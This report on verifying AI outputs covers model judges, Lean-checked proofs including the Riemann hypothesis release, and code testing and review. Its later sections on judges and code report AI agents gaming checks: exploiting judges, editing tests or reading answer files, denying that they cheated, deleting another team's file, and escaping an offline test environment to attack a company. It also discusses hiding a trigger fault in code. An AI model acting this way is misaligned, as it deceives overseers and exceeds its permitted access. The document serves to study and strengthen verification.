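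The evidence about model judges is stronger. Zhou had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without an answer key and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Approval did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so training on the model's own verdicts caused the inflation. Judges from other developers also accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after the training than before. Even a panel of three judges that all had to agree accepted 55% of them, up from 44%.

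Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. This matters because the difference between approval and accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^-,$$

where a is the accuracy and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The difference can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. With its reasoning restored, the model was about 84% accurate and the difference was only about 9 percentage points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. A second model, from the Gemma family, learned to exploit its judge in three of five training runs, so the outcome also depends on chance.

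Judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against simpler judges earned high rewards but did badly with a stronger judge, while those trained against reasoning judges did well with both. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that the models trained against reasoning judges succeeded partly by producing adversarial outputs. Approval from a stronger judge is therefore not enough to show that the answers have improved.

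### How to measure a judge

To measure a judge's accuracy, the verifier needs questions with known answers that nobody used to train the judge or adjust its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's instructions on 15 cases until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 cases, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. The AI under test also must not see the answers or receive rewards based on them.

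The verifier can easily create wrong answers by planting errors in correct ones, and then knows exactly which errors the judge should find. But Pandit and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble those that models make, so the test should include both kinds.

The most important figure is the false acceptance rate, which is how often the judge accepts wrong answers selected to pass. To measure this, the verifier collects many wrong answers to each question, keeps the one the judge rates highest and records whether the judge accepts it. If the AI will train against the judge, the verifier should also test wrong answers produced after training. In Zhou's experiment, the same judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. A judge that rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test probably has a false acceptance rate below 1% (with 95% confidence), but only for answers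 selected in the same way as those in the test.

Testing should continue throughout training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the model answered 100 held-out problems twice after every ten training steps, and the researchers tracked the share of answers that were wrong but accepted. They also built a deliberately flawed judge, which accepted any answer that was not in the required box. A model seeded with this kind of answer began to exploit the flaw after 150 steps. An unseeded model gave such answers only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw, so a judge can have a serious flaw that a whole training run doesn't reveal.

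The council can't test a judge on the council's own question, because nobody knows the answer. It could test the judge on old transport policies whose results are known, but those results may be in the judge's training data, and the test would then overstate how well the judge can predict a policy's results.

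## Mathematical proofs

When an AI writes a proof in ordinary language, the verifier has to read it or trust a model judge. The AI can instead write a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A formal proof is a certificate that a program can check without any information about the AI that wrote it.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. Here is a complete theorem:

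```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if h is a proof of "A and B", then "B and A" holds. The proof after it pairs the second half of h, which proves B, with the first half, which proves A, in that order. Lean checks the proof by working out the type of each half and confirming that the pair has the type "B and A". If the halves were in their original order, the pair would have the type "A and B", and Lean would reject it.

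In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this final check. People and AIs usually write a proof as a series of commands, which other parts of Lean turn into a full proof. Mistakes in those parts don't make the result unreliable, because the kernel checks the full proof.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of them, so it doesn't have to start from logic alone.

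If the kernel works correctly, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from Lean's axioms. Whether the statement is true also depends on the axioms, but *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that for some statements, the axioms only need to not contradict each other. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If some even number were a counterexample, Lean could prove that by checking all possible pairs of smaller primes, and this would contradict any proof of the conjecture.

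### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a procedure for judging claims that Lean has checked a theorem. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), consists of four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

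To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is only about positive whole numbers. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

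A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed one in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 equalled only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested.

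A statement can also contain an extra assumption. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) warns that this list omits anything written into the theorem as a hypothesis. For example, the list would not show the assumption in a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so somebody has to read the hypotheses as well.

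The amount a person has to read depends on the definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave the right one off the list and make the theorem false, but the same reasoning would not help with Karazoupis's statement.

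Answering the second question may require a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because compiling untrusted code can run programs that delete files.

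Even if the code compiles, it may prove something other than what the verifier read. It could redefine a familiar term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the theorem as an axiom. Lean's comparator tool is designed to detect this. The verifier supplies a short file that states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions and leaves the proof blank. The tool checks whether the AI's code proves exactly this statement using only permitted axioms. For the fourth question, the verifier runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

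### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

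OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to compare the error rates of papers with and without Lean code, but a kernel detects this kind of mistake. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically applied his four questions to many of the papers with code, though he had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

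### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would give the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

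On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). No referee could have read a proof that long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct because it satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria.

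The formal statement had existed in Mathlib before the proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In ordinary notation, with ζ for the zeta function and Re(s) for the real part of s, it is the claim that for every complex number s,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \text{ and } s\neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

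The statement includes the condition that s is not 1, even though zeta has no value at 1, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give zeta the value −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause study of the statement, recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked this condition until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the first version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

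Alpöge's release proves this statement and four related ones, three of which extend the hypothesis to the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. People had to read about twenty lines: the five statements, the definitions written for them and the list of axioms. Small details in these lines matter. Two of the statements apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, and *The Twenty Lines* shows that they would be false if "greater than" were "at least". The lines also use Mathlib's definitions, such as `riemannZeta` for the zeta function, so a reader relies on the experts who vetted them.

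Programs did everything else. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, recorded the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) that the theorems rely on and found no errors. Rubinstein finished on 21 November, one day after the release.

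On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. All six kernels in Rubinstein's test accepted it in a five-hour run. The two versions use different editions of Mathlib, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked both, said that nobody had formally proved the definitions in the two editions equivalent. This small gap doesn't affect the verdict on either version alone.

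The checks took far less time than a human reading would have:

| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the original proof | 20 cores | 52 hours |
| Check it with nanoda | 80 threads | 28 minutes |
| Check it with the kernel con-leche | 64 threads | 3 minutes |
| Compile the short version | 12 cores | 1–2 hours |

The first figure comes from *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026), the last from *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), and the other two from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Compiling takes longest because Lean has to turn the commands into full proofs. A verifier can skip this step by downloading the full proof that Sutherland exported, which is about 62 gigabytes. The verifier doesn't need to trust Sutherland's file, because the kernels check every step in it.

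### False proofs that passed the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

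A version of Nanoda about a week old had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof was built to exploit both flaws. Two separately written programs will rarely share an accidental mistake, but an adversary can look for a proof that triggers a different mistake in each.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers systems with smaller kernels, such as HOL Light, which build complicated definitions from a few basic rules instead of giving the kernel special rules for them.

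Later evidence supports independent checkers more strongly. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. In September, the release notes for version 4.34.0 of Lean (2026) described three more ways to prove a contradiction, which OpenAI's models had also found. Two of these did not work on nanoda, but the third did. So a second checker catches errors, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. Paulson's argument for small kernels still stands, since the Collatz bug was in one of the complicated features he would leave out.

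Lean's developers responded by adding kernels with their own correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the kernel con-leche under close human supervision and proved that the kernel can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking procedure, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers therefore added con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so con-leche is not entirely independent of the official kernel.

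Strict checkers can also fail to accept valid proofs. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check Alpöge's original proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof.

Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. A verifier who doesn't trust the prover can't rely on this, but exploiting the known bugs takes deliberately constructed input, which the verifier can search for. Schiller searched all 175,187 of Alpöge's files for commands that could bypass the kernel, read every match and found that none did, though he cautions that searching for particular words can't rule out every bypass.

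### What a checked statement establishes

Soon after Alpöge released the code, a critic named Nielsen argued that it contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One condition in its argument, supposedly about geometry, was defined as "True", so anything would satisfy it. Nielsen concluded that the code proved only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller traced the 1,478,219 items on which the theorem depends and confirmed that the empty condition is among them, but this doesn't invalidate the proof. A proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still valid if it also records that "True" is true. If a sound kernel accepts a proof of a statement with no hypotheses, the statement follows from the axioms, however strange the intermediate definitions look. To dispute the result, a critic would have to argue that the statement is wrong, that something bypassed the kernel, or that the kernel or the software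 around it has a bug.

A checked theorem does not vouch for an accompanying paper, however. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. They asked the model to translate this proof into Lean. It silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and Lean had checked it, but the written argument was still wrong.

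Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere can't cite the Lean check as evidence for it.

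They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts is in general harder than the halting problem. This is a serious obstacle to certifying whole books automatically. It matters less to a verifier who only wants to know whether one theorem is true, since the verifier can compare its statement with the translation and send the statement back if it is ambiguous. The difficulty did not arise for Alpöge's proof, because there was no paper to translate.

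### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read, criticise and reuse its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers and raises three objections to machine-checked proofs, concerning specification, regress and utility.

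On specification, DeMillo and Lipton cite Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the corners, edges and faces of a solid. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another century to find the right definition of the solids it covers. This shows how hard it can be to state a theorem, but a proof assistant would have helped, because nobody could have proved the formula in Lean from a definition that included picture frames. DeMillo and Lipton's broader claim, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, is hard to reconcile with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

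The regress objection raises a real worry, as the Collatz case shows, but the chain of trust is now much less fragile than the objection suggests. The objection is that someone who trusts the kernel must also trust the compiler that built it, the operating system and so on, and that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything. A flaw in one kernel would have been enough to fool a verifier who used only that kernel, but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past several kernels, including one with a correctness proof.

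Their last and strongest objection is that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and no one learns a new technique from it. That bit is enough for someone who has to accept or reject an answer, but not for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true or what else the method could prove.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to Alpöge's proof with help from three AI models. Two days after the release, the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself of them. That description is fair for most readers, although anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the verification.

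In September, Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers were using Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim theorems before writing explanations of them. This gives researchers an incentive to publish the formal proof and leave the explanation to others.

### Compared with human refereeing

Referees can miss errors that a kernel would catch, because a kernel checks every step equally strictly, however plausible the conclusion. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of existing papers, including one by Noam Zeilberger. Zeilberger (2026) reported that the formalisation exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, which peer review had missed, and supplied an easy fix. Zeilberger suspects that the referees read the passage a bit too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true.

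Authors can be unsure of their own proofs too. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, was not entirely sure of one of his. Johan Commelin helped to formalise it, which he expected to take a year or more. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Lean had confirmed the proof.

Long proofs also take experts a long time to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

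Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to replace this kind of reading. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, by Hales's estimate. Anthropic's system wrote its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A verifier can now reasonably require an AI to formalise its own proofs, which leaves most of the work to the prover.

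People still have to read the statement, and the time this takes depends little on the length of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read about twenty lines, which built on definitions that experts had already vetted. For a theorem in a new field, where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, they might have to read thousands of lines. A journal could then ask its referees to focus on the definitions and on whether the written explanation matches the formal proof, while the kernel checks the individual steps.

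## Code

A verifier can run a program, but not a proof in ordinary language. Running the program on a few inputs takes almost no effort, but it shows only what the program does on those inputs. A formal proof can cover every input, but someone has to state exactly what the program should do. Random tests of stated properties, comparison with a reference program and human review fall between these two in effort and strength.

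### Tests that a wrong program passes

Suppose an AI writes this sorting function in Python:

```
def sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The developer runs three tests. The function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4] into [4, 5], and returns an empty list unchanged. It passes all three but is still wrong, because Python's `set` discards repeated values. Given [2, 1, 2], the function returns [1, 2]. A shop that used it to sort the day's payments would lose a payment whenever two customers paid the same amount.

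Developers can evaluate a set of tests by planting bugs on purpose and counting how many the tests catch. This is more informative than coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, which developers often use instead. In this example, a single test achieves 100% coverage and still misses the bug. The three tests would catch a version that omits the last number and a version that sorts in descending order, but they would miss one that drops repeats. The developer would then know to add a test on a list with a repeated value.

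In random testing, the verifier states properties that every output must have, and a program generates the inputs. In a sorted list, no number is smaller than the one before it, and every number appears as often as it did in the input. The verifier doesn't need to know any right answers in advance, but the choice of inputs matters. Suppose the sorting code mishandles repeated numbers. If each list contains ten random whole numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so a thousand tests have a 96% chance of missing the bug. If the numbers are between 1 and 10, the first test will almost certainly find it.

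The verifier can also compare the function's outputs with those of a trusted program, such as a slow sorting function that is simple enough to check by hand. This is useful when an AI rewrites old software whose behaviour nobody has fully described. However, the comparison treats the old program's mistakes as correct. It can also reject right answers. For example, if the task is to sort people by surname, two people called Smith can appear in either order, but the comparison accepts only the order that the trusted program produces.

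None of these checks is likely to catch a fault that an AI has hidden. For example, the function could sort correctly unless the list begins with one particular 64-bit number. A random test has a $2^{-64}$ chance of using that number, so a billion tests would almost certainly all pass. Someone reading the function might see the problem immediately, because a comparison with one unexplained number stands out in a short program.

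For sorting, the verifier can also check every output when the function is in use. Confirming the two properties takes less work than sorting a long list, and it exposes a wrong output regardless of the cause. Most software has no such check, because nobody has written down everything its output should satisfy.

### How often maintainers accept code that passes tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the code and the report and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. A program then runs two sets of tests, one for the reported problem and one for features that worked before the patch.

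METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

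The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only for their style or quality, so it doesn't follow that half of the patches were wrong. The models also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human developer would, and the newest of them dates from September 2025. METR's earlier comparison, from 2025, covered only one model and 18 harder tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

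Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI found that this can happen in such benchmarks when developers write the tests to confirm one specific change. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed in some way. When METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. On this benchmark, then, failing the tests is much stronger evidence that a patch is bad than passing them is that it is good.

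### When reviewers can't keep up

Reading code takes time, and AI has increased the amount of code to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Output, measured as the number of code changes each engineer completed per month, doubled within ten months, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

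The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only if they notice a problem and decide that removing the change is the best fix. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

Human review also failed to keep pace. The company's number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. If the AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, the company may not find out for a long time.

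Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than on changes in early 2024. The decline for other changes was 54%, so reviewers were reading less closely in general. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review.

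### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

An AI that knows the three tests for the sorting function can write a program that stores the three expected answers. An AI agent, which can use a computer as well as write text, might edit the tests instead. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning in which OpenAI's models decided during training to pass a test without doing the work it was meant to check.

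On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, not all of which involve writing code. The figures below are averages over 25 scenarios. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

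| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

The estimates are uncertain enough that the order of the best models could easily change. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best models and the worst two is much too large to be due to chance. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about 80 of 10,000 similar tasks.

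Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity problems. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the files that contained the answers. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

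Asking the AI whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A verifier should therefore run the tests on a separate computer, with a copy of the tests that the agent could never read or change. Isolating the agent itself is harder. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark in July escaped a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They had been looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Testing the sorting function on new random lists makes stored answers useless, but it still won't reveal a fault that only one 64-bit number triggers.

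### Proving that the sorting function is correct

A formal proof can rule out such a fault. In the programming language Dafny, the developer writes the specification next to the program, and software tries to prove that the program meets it. Here is a specification for sorting a list a into a list b:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
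```

The last two lines require each number in b to be no larger than any number after it, but they don't require b to contain the numbers from a. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny will accept it. McConnell and colleagues' example of a faulty sorting checker has the same gap.

The developer might then require a and b to contain the same values. This excludes the empty list but not the AI's original function, since [1, 2] and [2, 1, 2] contain the same values. The specification must also require each value to appear equally often in a and b, which takes one more line in Dafny: `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`.

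| What the specification requires | Accepts a program that always returns an empty list | Accepts a program that drops repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers in order, same values | No | Yes |
| Numbers in order, same values equally often | No | No |

The last specification allows only one output for each input, so a proof covers the 64-bit trigger and everything else that affects the output, but it doesn't cover speed. A program could meet the specification by trying every possible order until it found the right one, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Before relying on a specification, a verifier can check that it rejects programs with planted bugs, as with a set of tests.

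Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most software. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel is correct, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C code. AI can now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write both a program and a proof that it met a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. For most tasks they had five attempts, with error messages after each failure.

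The tasks were not all the same, so these rates don't show that Dafny is three times as good as Lean. Dafny and Verus also find many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the models had to write more of the proof themselves. On an easier type of task, in which the model is given a Dafny program and has to make the proof work, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Most of these tasks involved a single function, and the results predate the models of 2026. A larger example is con-leche, Claude's verified proof-checking kernel. The program is demanding, but its specification is unusually clear. Mathematicians have already defined what counts as a valid proof, while no comparable definition exists for a good payroll system.

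AI also helps to write specifications, which is riskier. In Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, language models produced many of the specifications by translating documentation or specifications in other languages. The researchers had another model compare the translations with the originals, and they inspected a random sample. A handful of the specifications accepted trivial programs, either because the translation had lost something or because a person had written an incomplete original. They also had to screen the answers for known tricks, such as a command that makes Lean accept a statement without proof. Someone other than the AI has to approve the specification, as with a checklist that an AI writes for its own answer.

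### Finding a security flaw and showing that none remains

Suppose the sorting function is written in C and sometimes writes a number past the end of the list, into memory that belongs to another part of the program. An AI can prove this by supplying a list that makes the program crash, and the verifier only needs to run the program on that list. But the crash is not a security flaw if only the program's owner can choose the list, because an attacker then gains nothing. Someone who knows how people use the program has to decide whether the crash matters.

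This kind of judgment has become a bottleneck. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in important software. For the open-source part of the work, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
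| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a review by these firms, partly because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

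The security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's own figure of 629 fixes is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

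The unfixed reports aren't necessarily wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. By contrast, of 34 reports from Anthropic examined by the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. *VulnCheck's After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the other nine still awaited assessment. One project can't establish an overall error rate, but it shows that unconfirmed reports can create a lot of work for maintainers.

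The maintainer can easily confirm that a fix stops the original attack, but it is harder to confirm that the fix hasn't broken something else or left a similar flaw nearby.

Even years of testing don't show that code is free of flaws. The web browser Firefox had been tested for years when Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

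If two searches are independent, a verifier can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one AI finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second AI found half of the first one's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 100 flaws, of which the AIs have found 70 and missed about 30. But the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the AIs don't tend to miss the same ones. If some flaws are hard for both to find, the real number is higher, and an AI that planted a flaw on purpose would have chosen one of those.

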